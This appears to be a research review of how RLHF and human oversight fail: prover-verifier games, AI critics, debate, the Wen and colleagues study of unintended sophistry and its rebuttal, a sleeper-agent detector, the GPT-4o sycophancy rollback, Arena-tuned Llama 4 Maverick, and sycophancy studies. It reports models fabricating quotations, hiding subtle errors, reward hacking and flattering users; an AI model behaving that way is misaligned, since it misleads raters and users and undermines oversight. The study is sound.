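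The sneaky prover's solutions changed from bizarre to subtle. One early solution to a problem about unsold lemonade explains that lemonade is a sweet drink, speculates about the seller's relatives and brings in fate, yet the verifier gave it a high score. A solution from a later round works out the cost of painting three rooms. It correctly adds up 1,150 square feet, but when it divides by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers, it gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the roommates buy four gallons rather than three, and each pays $100 rather than $75. Every other step follows, so a rater would have to redo the division to catch the error.

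In a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed, raters labeled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but the share fell over the rounds. Only ten raters took part. They had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. Practice may have hidden part of the decline, or fatigue or boredom may have caused all of it.

The verifier's size affected the kind of failure. A verifier ten times smaller than usual rewarded gibberish such as "Let us introduce some useful notations to explain about some useful labels", and when asked for the age of a girl's father, the prover answered 385 dollars. Repeated training of a better verifier left mainly errors that were hard to see. However, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the solutions were again hard to read.

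### Critics that point out flaws

A critic model reads an output and writes down what might be wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to do this by imitating human-written critiques. The outputs were summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom is in a video game.

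OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that raters who saw eight critiques of each summary found about 50% more flaws than raters who saw none, and that most of the flaws they reported came directly from the critiques. The researchers also tested raters on summaries that people had written to contain important but subtle flaws. Raters spotted the intended flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. That is a large improvement, but raters with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that takes people only about ten minutes.

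The critic didn't describe some flaws to the raters. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at classifying an answer as flawed than at writing a critique that identified the flaw, and the gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. A developer could still use the classification to warn raters, but they would have to find the flaw themselves.

Models that write critiques also report flaws that don't exist. Saunders and colleagues' models had to write a critique when asked, even if the summary was perfect. The researchers therefore trained them to estimate separately whether a summary had any flaw and whether a critique was valid, and these estimates can be used to filter out bad critiques. Counting the flaws found doesn't measure how often critiques lead raters to think less of good summaries.

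*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used RLHF to train language models to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The model critics also invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Contractors working with a model critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

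How much false alarms matter depends on how good the outputs already are. A hypothetical critic might flag 80% of faulty programs and 10% of sound ones. If 50 of 100 programs are faulty, it flags 40 faulty programs and 5 sound ones, so a rater can take its warnings seriously. If only 10 are faulty, it flags 8 faulty programs and 9 sound ones. More than half of its warnings are then false, and the rater has to check every warning independently, which is the work the critic was supposed to save.

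A critic trained with RLHF can also learn to write convincing reports of bugs that don't exist, if raters reward plausible descriptions without running the code. The 63% preference for the model's critiques is therefore weaker evidence than the number of real bugs the model caught.

### Time, sources and opponents

The experiments gave raters different amounts of time and information:

| | What raters could see | Time | Help tested | Result |
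|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Arguments and short quotes | Rater stops when ready, with a small cost per round | An opponent | Right answers rose from 74% to 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Arguments and verified quotes | Three rounds, up to 900 words in all | An opponent | Right answers rose from 78% to 88% |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Whole problem and solution | 45 seconds | Training for checkable solutions | Raters as accurate as with the starting model |
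| Saunders and colleagues | Whole text and summary | About 10 minutes for a typical summary | Eight critiques | Planted flaws found rose from 27% to 45% |

The percentages in the last column measure different things. A rater guessing between two answers is right half the time, but one looking for a planted flaw has almost no chance of guessing it. Still, Saunders and colleagues' unassisted raters missed 73% of the planted flaws even though they had the whole text. A rater with the source can find an error, but only by checking the right part of it.

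Debate opponents and critics both direct the rater's attention, but a debate has two safeguards against false alarms. The other side can answer an unfair attack, and the rater knows that exactly one of the two answers is right. A rater with a list of critiques has neither safeguard, because nobody defends the summary and it may have several flaws or none. Most chatbot users are in a worse position than either group of raters, because they see one fluent answer, with no opponent to challenge it and no reason to expect a mistake.

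### Planted errors and ordinary ones

Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person depends on one expert who may be wrong, but a consultant with the wrong answer is trying to win, while an RLHF-trained model may just have made a mistake. A model that has misread a story might readily provide the contradicting passage when asked, whereas most mistakes in Khan and colleagues' consultancies happened because the judge didn't get such a passage. Raters may therefore catch ordinary errors more easily, unless training has also rewarded answers that leave out contrary evidence.

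Other features of the experiments make raters look better than they would be in practice. Each question had two answers, one of them wrong, which gave raters reason to be suspicious. The models were also sometimes bad at deliberately defending wrong answers, a problem that doesn't arise when a model defends its own unintended mistake. Khan and colleagues report that debaters assigned the wrong answer tended to concede, and the researchers chose tempting wrong answers partly to prevent this. In one of Kirchner and colleagues' late sneaky solutions, November has 11 days.

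Researchers can therefore use deliberately misleading outputs to test whether raters would miss a certain kind of error and whether an aid helps them find it. Because the researchers decide how many errors to include, these tests don't measure how often ordinary training produces such errors.

In an experiment closer to ordinary training, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score, without instructing it to be right or wrong. They continued until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Overoptimization might happen this way in RLHF. They then repeated the process with verifiers trained on the resulting mistakes. Raters' accuracy did not differ significantly across three rounds, but this result came from the same flawed pilot, which compared the optimized provers with each other and not with the model before training.

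McAleese and colleagues' critics found hundreds of errors that nobody had planted in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. Raters had evidently accepted real mistakes, but the finding doesn't establish whether RLHF had made them more convincing. Testing that requires raters to judge answers to the same questions from a model before and after ordinary RLHF, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used data from both of the story projects.

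## 2024 to 2025: raters' errors before and after RLHF, and the dispute over the result

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's wrong outputs harder to catch even when nobody asks the model to mislead. They had people judge programs and answers to reading questions that the same models produced before and after RLHF, and compared each verdict with a known answer. RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but raters approved more outputs overall and far more of the wrong ones.

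In late 2025, three researchers who had tried to build on the experiment's code argued that faults in the training caused much of this effect. When they fixed the faults in one of the three setups, training made the model more accurate. They did not repeat the human judging, so their results are evidence about why the model wrote misleading answers, and much less about whether people believed those answers.

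### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

The reading questions came from QuALITY, the dataset behind Khan and colleagues' debates, but this time raters could see the passages. For each question, the model chose one of two options and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters had three minutes to look over the question, both options, the passage and the model's output and decide which option was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, so a rater would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish one, and could realistically only skim or search for a phrase.

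The programs were attempts at problems from APPS, a set of difficult coding exercises. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Raters had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The interface stopped them from copying the code, so they couldn't paste it into ChatGPT.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork. After a trial on ten arguments, they kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy and especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. To judge the programs, they hired 20 people, mainly engineering and computer science students, and kept 10. The remaining raters were probably harder to mislead than typical paid raters.

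In each setup, raters judged both versions' answers to 250 questions. Both versions were right on about 100 questions and wrong on about 100, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers then weighted the verdicts to restore the ordinary mix of questions. No rater judged the same question twice or knew which version had written an answer.

Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a mistaken one. For programs, pay also depended on stated confidence. A verdict with full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if mistaken, and one with 75% confidence paid $4 or $2. A rater who was guessing would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence and $3 by claiming 75%. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as probabilities.

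### Three stand-ins for a rater

For the reading task, the base model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to imitate 531 answers and arguments from Michael and colleagues' debate project. For the programming task, it was a DeepSeek model of the same size trained to imitate APPS's reference solutions. The researchers then trained both with PPO.

They tried two reward models on the reading task. One was trained on raters' verdicts on answers and the arguments for them, collected in Khan and colleagues' project, so it predicted whether a rater would accept an argument. The other was trained on about 39,000 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a common source of data on general preferences.

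The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they first ran a pilot to see how raters checked code. Raters relied on simple tests, about 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the problem's own tests, meaning the two that the most base-model programs passed.

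This reward, based on whether a program passed two easy tests, was crude, but it predicted raters' verdicts better than true correctness did. In the main experiment, its correlation with the verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. The correlation for true correctness was 0.49.

### More approval, and more mistakes

| | Reading, reward from story verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs, reward from two easy tests |
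|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after RLHF | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong. The reading task had two options per question, so on these questions both versions gave the same wrong answer and differed only in their arguments for it.

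Each false positive rate is based on roughly 100 questions, so its margin of error is about ten points either way. The increases are too large for these margins to readily explain, and most raters did worse on the trained model's outputs, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weakest for the programs. Nine of the ten raters made more errors, but with so few people, the test for an average increase barely reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading setup).

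Raters tried as hard to judge the model's outputs after RLHF as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

After RLHF, raters also accepted more wrong reading answers with full confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, even though the pay favored claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues suspect that raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

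As a control, the researchers trained the same models with true correctness as the reward and had raters judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose. Approval rose slightly in one task and fell in the other, and false positives increased much less than with the proxy rewards. On the reading task, this training rewarded only the choice of answer, not the explanation, so the arguments weren't very convincing and raters often said they were unsure. Evidently, reinforcement learning makes wrong outputs persuasive only when the reward favors persuasion.

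### Lenient or misled

The higher false positive rates could still mean only that raters had become more lenient, but the published totals are enough to check. Let a be the approval rate, e the error rate and c the share of outputs that are right. Every approved output is either right or wrong, and every mistake is either a wrong output approved or a right one rejected. Adding a and e therefore counts the wrong, approved outputs twice and the right outputs once, which means that the share of all outputs that are both wrong and approved is

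(a + e − c) / 2

If the share of correct outputs doesn't change, the share of outputs that are wrong but approved rises by half the sum of the increases in raters' approval rate and error rate. The rest of the change in the approval rate must come from correct outputs.

| Change per 100 outputs | Reading, story verdicts | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and approved | +10.8 | +8.4 | +14.4 |
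| Right and approved | −4.8 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

Correctness changed slightly, but a two-point gain would shift these figures by only one output per hundred. Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. When the reward came from story verdicts, raters approved fewer correct outputs, whereas greater leniency alone would have led them to approve more.

Before RLHF, raters on the reading task were wrong slightly less than half the time. After the model was trained on the story verdicts, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Some of these errors are milder than they sound, because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, so a rater who was unsure about a right answer was marked wrong.

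### How wrong answers got past the raters

The base model's wrong arguments often contained contradictions that exposed the error. One argued for option A at length, then ended with evidence for B, the model's chosen answer. The rater complained that the argument was for both. Self-contradiction is a reasonable sign of error, and raters were right to use it. After RLHF, the model's arguments more often supported one answer from beginning to end, even when that answer was wrong.

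Both versions also made up evidence, but raters found the trained model's fabrications more convincing. When asked about the effect of redirecting funds toward open-access journals, which are free to read, both versions wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. The base model offered general remarks about subscriptions and fees. The trained model presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and gains of billions of dollars a year. "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct," a rater wrote. Wen and colleagues classify the statistics as fabricated. Even if genuine, they wouldn't support the answer, because they describe gains to whole economies, not to publishers.

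A rater can expose an invented quotation by searching the passage for it, but that doesn't work for a genuine quotation used selectively. In one story, the Belphins are robots who govern Earth. The base model and the trained model both called them an alien race and quoted lines from the story. The rater noticed that the base model's quotation didn't rule out robots. The trained model quoted lines about an origin beyond the stars, and the rater concluded that it had provided the evidence needed.

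Some of the trained model's arguments contained a gap in otherwise orderly reasoning. One question was about how hybrid journals differ from fully open-access ones. The trained model's answer was that hybrid journals follow what publishers call "green" practice, because they let authors pay to make an article free. The rater found this logic reasonable, although the conclusion doesn't follow. The base model gave the same wrong answer, but its argument was that hybrid journals mix "gold" and "green", and the rater immediately saw that a mixture of both couldn't be the difference.

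Raters misjudged programs by relying on tests they wrote themselves. In the cases described, faulty programs from the trained model passed all three to five of a rater's tests, while faulty programs from the base model typically failed the first. Sometimes the rater approved the worse program. In one pair, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the base model's passed 58.3%, yet the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests and the base model's failed the first.

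Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler and equally good explanation is that training rewarded programs for handling easy inputs, and raters tested them on easy inputs.

The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read. They had more branching and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that let a reader check one step at a time. In the pair above, the base model put its logic in a single function called "check", where a rater could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops and conditions, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. These programs may well have looked odd, but they passed the tests, and the raters' task was to judge whether they worked.

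As another shortcut, raters looked for lines that would fail in unusual cases. One problem describes a cinema queue in which each person holds a 25-, 50- or 100-ruble note and the clerk starts with no change. The base model's program looked back at the previous two customers without checking that there were any. The rater expected it to read past the edge of the list and rejected it. Python would have read from the other end of the queue instead of crashing, but the verdict was right. The trained model's program checked the position, had no obvious flaw and passed five tests, but it was still wrong.

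### Intended and unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues call this failure U-Sophistry, for unintended sophistry. It occurs when training makes a model's wrong outputs more convincing to people, although nobody designed the training to produce deception. They contrast it with I-Sophistry, in which researchers deliberately cause the misleading behavior through the prompt, the training examples or the reward. The answers that Sharma and colleagues' raters judged in 2023 are I-Sophistry, because the researchers had instructed a model to argue for misconceptions. The broken summaries that Paulus and colleagues reported in 2017 were unintended, but they didn't mislead anyone.

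The distinction matters for detecting flawed code. Other researchers had tested a detector on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. They recorded the network's internal activity for a "yes" and for a "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", took the difference, and measured how far the activity for a new output lay in that direction. The detector scored 99.3% at separating the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its sound ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues built a stronger version, but it did little better than guessing on their RLHF-trained programming model.

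They conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on deliberately misleading models to test detectors meant to catch unintended misleading behavior. The result also suggests that "mislead" should be read in a weak sense. A sleeper agent has a distinct state in which it writes bad code, and a detector can look for that state, but a model that has only learned to write programs that pass easy tests may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong.

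### Stories cut to a tenth

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute that this sophistry arose from standard training. They first ran the original code on the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and got a similar training result, with the proxy reward rising while accuracy fell slightly.

They also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter as the answer in about 98% of cases, A in some runs and B in others. The base model that the original team had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, which the team hadn't known. A rater who saw one answer at a time would have had no reason to find a "B" odd.

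One explanation is that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but not this much. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, it judged that the shortened version lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. Without that information, a model can do little but guess and argue persuasively for its guess.

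However, GPT-4o had to decide whether the shortened story led *unambiguously* to the right answer, and a model can do better than chance on weaker evidence. In Wen and colleagues' control run, which rewarded only right answers, the model became more accurate. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model must have found something useful in the text or in the wording of the options.

The reward models were worse off, because they received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, and none of the story. This is unusual. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, for example, the summarizer, the reward model and the raters all had the whole post. A reward model without the story can reward an argument that sounds right, but it can reward accuracy only through hints in the wording.

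The critics say the original paper mentions none of this, which is slightly too harsh about the missing passage. A table in the paper's appendix lists what each reward model received, and the passage isn't included. But the table also omits the passage for the model being trained, which did see part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out which models had access to it.

The programming setup had milder problems. The code limited each problem description to 384 tokens, which cut off the end of about 30% of them. (Chandna and colleagues' summary gives 35%.) It also limited the programs to 384 tokens, and a program cut off at that limit fails its tests. This could have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

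### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then retrained the reading model, giving both it and the reward model access to the whole story. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can take in 128,000 tokens. They also had the model reason before answering, whereas the original answered first and then justified its answer. Their new prompts describe a checker that marks each quotation as genuine or not, so an invented quotation could now lower the model's reward.

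Finally, they put the cuts back while keeping the other changes.

| | Accuracy before and after training | Did accuracy fall as the proxy reward rose? |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | about 52% → about 50% | Yes |
| New model and prompts, whole story | 49% → 72% | No |
| New model and prompts, shortened story | little better than chance | No |

When the whole story was included, training on the same kind of reward that had apparently made the model more persuasive made it much more accurate. This seriously weakens the claim that a standard pipeline would have produced the original result. If a model can earn a higher reward by becoming more accurate, developers have less reason to worry that it will learn only to sound convincing.

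The last row, however, casts doubt on the critics' own explanation. Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, by which they mean accuracy falling while the proxy reward rises. But when they removed the text again, the hacking did not return. Something else in the new setup had already stopped it, perhaps the newer model, the reasoning or the checking of quotations. They acknowledge that they didn't separate these causes. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

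Their definition also leaves out the case that matters most here, in which approval rises without a fall in accuracy. Wen and colleagues found this in their human evaluation, where correctness stayed about the same. The model with shortened stories learned hardly anything about the right answers, and if its proxy reward still rose, it may have learned to write better arguments for its guesses. The re-run had no human raters, so it couldn't test this.

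The re-run also covered only one of the three setups. The critics argue that the reading setup with story verdicts has the same faults. This seems right, because its reward model was never given a story, even in its own training. They did not retrain the programming model.

### Hurried raters and blind reward models

The original team replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They argued that real raters with limited time can't check a long article against every answer, and that a reward model that never sees the article simulates this. They also pointed to experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues, in which judges didn't have the story either. They defended the shortened inputs by saying that popular training software often truncates text, and that smaller companies may lack the computing power to train on long documents even if the leading laboratories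 have it.

The point about time is partly right. Raters with three minutes and a 5,000-token passage were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, so a reward model trained on their judgments would have learned only a little about accuracy. But those raters had the passage, and they were right more often than chance. A reward model without the passage loses most of that advantage and still favors persuasive arguments, so it exaggerates the problem it is meant to simulate.

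The comparison with the debate experiments is weaker. Khan and colleagues' judges knew which quotations were genuine. Without that help, a judge who can't see the story has no way to tell an invented quotation from a real one.

The time limit on raters also doesn't explain why the model didn't receive most of the story. Overworked raters are normal in RLHF, but it is less normal for a model to have to argue about a text it has mostly not been given. Something similar could happen when a chatbot retrieves only part of a long document. Truncation may be common in training software, but a developer who read a few of these prompts would probably have noticed that the questions couldn't be answered.

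The two sides also disagree about what "unintended" means. In their reply, Wen and colleagues described the experiment as a model organism, a system that researchers build to exhibit a failure so that they can study it. They said they had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people, and that intention is a matter of degree. The critics think the setup is closer to I-Sophistry, the intended kind. It seems fair to accept that nobody intended the model to deceive raters. But Wen and colleagues had also claimed that the sophistry arose from "standard, innocuous practices", and a fault in the setup is not standard practice even if it was accidental.

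### The cause and the verdicts

In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), which Fluri co-supervised, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue that claims about what a model does need different evidence from claims about what causes it. They also complain that researchers often report results from a single configuration without testing whether the results depend on it. They took one set of outputs from another kind of experiment and rescored it using different automatic judges and cutoffs. The measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

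The distinction separates two claims that the original paper joins. One is that standard RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. For reading questions, the evidence for this is now weak, because the training wasn't standard and a more realistic version gave the opposite result on accuracy. The other claim is that raters, with the passage beside them and money at stake, accepted the trained model's wrong answers more often than the base model's. The cut stories don't affect that finding, because it doesn't depend on how the model came to write its arguments.

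The programming result is the better evidence of a general danger. The critics would be somewhat surprised if the shortened inputs explained most of it. The model saw the full problem about 70% of the time, and the reward was a plausible imitation of what raters actually did. But the reward captured one habit of raters, testing only easy cases, and training exploited that habit thoroughly. Ordinary RLHF instead uses a reward model trained on people's choices. Such a model might learn the same habit alongside better ones, and the experiment can't show how much the better ones would help.

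Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when the feedback comes from paid raters.

Higher accuracy wouldn't rule the problem out, either. Suppose the corrected model's wrong answers became as convincing as the original's, so that raters accepted 70.2% of them instead of 46.7%. Raters would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 outputs before training, at 49% accuracy, and would accept about 20 afterwards, at 72% accuracy. They would let through fewer errors in total but catch a much smaller share of those that remained.

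No one appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment since. The corrected model still answered 28% of questions wrong. Giving raters three minutes to judge each of those answers, along with the base model's wrong answers to the same questions, would settle much of the argument.

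## 2025 to 2026: chatbots whose optimized style pleased voters and users

Companies also optimize chatbots for the approval of ordinary users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that its test users had liked. The same month, Meta faced complaints about a chatbot that had come second in a public vote. In both cases, people approved of the answers they saw, but others who had read many answers or were looking for faults thought something was wrong.

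The oddity may have been visible only across many answers, like the smiling characters in the 2019 story continuations. Or perhaps nothing was hidden, and the critics just wanted different things from a chatbot.

### An update that test users liked

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Other changes involved the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

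The new model's results on OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good before the release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In such trials, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how people use the product. OpenAI gave no figures for this trial, so the size of the preference is unknown.

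Experienced staff also spend a lot of time talking to each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but testers didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that weird models are common during development and that testers can find it very hard to work out what is off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favorable results from users, and it released the update.

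The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The testers noticed something that did not show up in the measurements, but this is weak evidence that noticing the oddity depended on how many answers a person saw. The trial users probably saw more than one answer too. The testers also knew OpenAI's written rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy, and their job was to look for faults.

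OpenAI's comments support both explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That suggests users who enjoy flattery at first may tire of it. But OpenAI also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. Some users may have liked the update and would have kept liking it.

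Lambert suggests that developers might narrow the gap between what paid raters prefer and what users prefer by learning from what users do, such as closing a tab or asking for a new answer. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was a more direct signal from users, but OpenAI believes it probably made the sycophancy worse, so users' feedback is biased too.

### The Maverick that voters saw

Chatbot Arena's visitors read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one or call a tie. Its operators, previously known as LMSYS and LMArena and now as Arena, convert the votes into one score per model. As Bakshi and colleagues explain, the gap between two models' scores, s_i − s_j, is the log odds that model i beats model j. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model uses the same formula but scores single outputs instead of whole models. A company that tunes a chatbot to win these votes is therefore optimizing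 for something very close to an ordinary RLHF reward.

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version" rather than the model it released. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena called this version "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer. LMArena changed its policies and tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

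LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder reported that the model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers and often used emoticons. A voter normally saw a single conversation, while anyone who reads through the published contests will see these habits repeatedly. But people who read them also knew which model they were reading and why it was controversial, so their reaction isn't a fair test of whether the answers look odd when someone reads many of them.

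The drop from second to 32nd also exaggerates the difference between the two versions. Scores on the leaderboard were often so close that a small change in score could lower a model's rank by many places. The two versions may have differed in more than style.

### Taking length and formatting out of the votes

The operators already had a way to estimate how much of a model's score came from its presentation. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they introduced "style control", which adds four terms to the formula for the log odds:

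s_i − s_j + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z terms compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For answers with a and b tokens, the length term is (a − b)/(a + b), rescaled, so a gap of 20 tokens counts 17 times as much between answers of 20 and 40 tokens as between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the γ coefficients and the models' scores together from the votes.

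Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If the rescaling puts the terms in standard deviations, as seems likely, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of otherwise even contests. Controlling for these features left the top model in first place, but Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

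LMSYS warns that the regression doesn't completely separate style from substance. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression may then attribute some of the improvement to length.

Experimental Maverick fell only from second to fifth under style control. The released version ranked 32nd, so the four features that style control adjusts for probably explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions.

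Tone may explain some of the rest. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published the same month, used another language model to label each answer's tone, then added tone and emoji count to the regression. Experimental Maverick lost places under the combined controls. In the uncorrected votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But the coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so emojis made almost no difference between answers of the same length, format and tone. Emojis were one of the most conspicuous features of Maverick's answers, but they may have had little to do with its success.

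Voters may also like an answer's tone without being able to judge its content. In LMArena's example of the very positive tone, a chatbot is asked which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. It names James Dean, adds several emojis, and gives the year the dog died and a list of sources. LMArena doesn't say whether the answer is true, and a voter would have had to look it up.

Arena has since begun to check facts. In July 2026, it reported that it had extracted more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 contests and used automated search agents to estimate whether each was true. In contests without web search, chatbots averaged five claims per answer, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one. The real proportion is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster in some answers.

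Models that did better in the votes tended to be slightly more accurate, but the relationship was weak. Most of the top models lost points when Arena gave accuracy more weight, and Meta's muse-spark-1.1 lost a lot. This comparison favors chatbots that refuse to answer, since a refusal makes no false claims. It also doesn't show whether the people who voted for inaccurate answers found the errors convincing or noticed them and preferred the answers anyway.

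### One "nuanced" in 185 abstracts

Some habits, such as overusing particular words, are almost impossible to see in a single answer. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) took about 9,850 medical abstracts from 2020 and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue each one from its midpoint. One was the base model, and the other had been trained further, including on human preferences. The further-trained version used 814 different words significantly more often than the base model did. All but one of those words were also significantly more frequent in its continuations than in the abstracts' original second halves.

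The largest increase was for "nuanced", from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The lower figure represents only about one use in the whole sample, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. Even at the higher rate, the word appears about once in 19,500 words, or roughly once in 185 abstracts of 105 words each, so someone who reads one abstract cannot tell that the model overuses it.

To find out whether raters encourage such words, Juzek and Ward had the trained model write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. They paired the abstract that relied most on the overused words with the one that relied on them least, and kept 30 pairs of similar length in which the difference was large. They excluded abstracts with "delve" and other words that readers already associated with AI. They recruited 400 people, 90% in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because technology companies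 often hire raters in the Global South. After removing inattentive and very fast participants, they had 4,039 choices.

Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. The researchers call this highly significant, but their main test treats the choices as independent, even though each participant judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 judgments. A second analysis accounts for these repeated judgments, but it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero when it should test whether it differs from 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split and makes it weak evidence of any preference.

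If the preference is real, training could still amplify it, just as it can amplify a slight preference for confidence. With the same β of 0.05, the odds of a word-heavy abstract would rise about sevenfold.

It wouldn't explain "nuanced", though. In pairs where the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The overall average implies that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward noticed the difference afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" does. If so, people who have read enough AI text can recognize an overused word from a single example, and including it no longer makes them more likely to prefer the text.

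### Answers that take the user's side

Sharma and colleagues' raters judged sycophantic answers to other people's misconceptions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tests how sycophantic answers about conflicts between people affect the person they side with. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy on participants' ratings, adjusted for personal characteristics such as attitudes to AI.

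| Participant's rating | Effect of sycophancy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.38 | 0.09 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.29 | 0.09 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +0.31 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.51 | 0.13 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.08 | 0.12 |
| Likelihood of repairing the conflict | −0.53 | 0.14 |

Participants thought the sycophantic answers were better and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. The effect on their conviction was larger for people with more favorable attitudes to AI. This was the only such difference between participants that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons tested.

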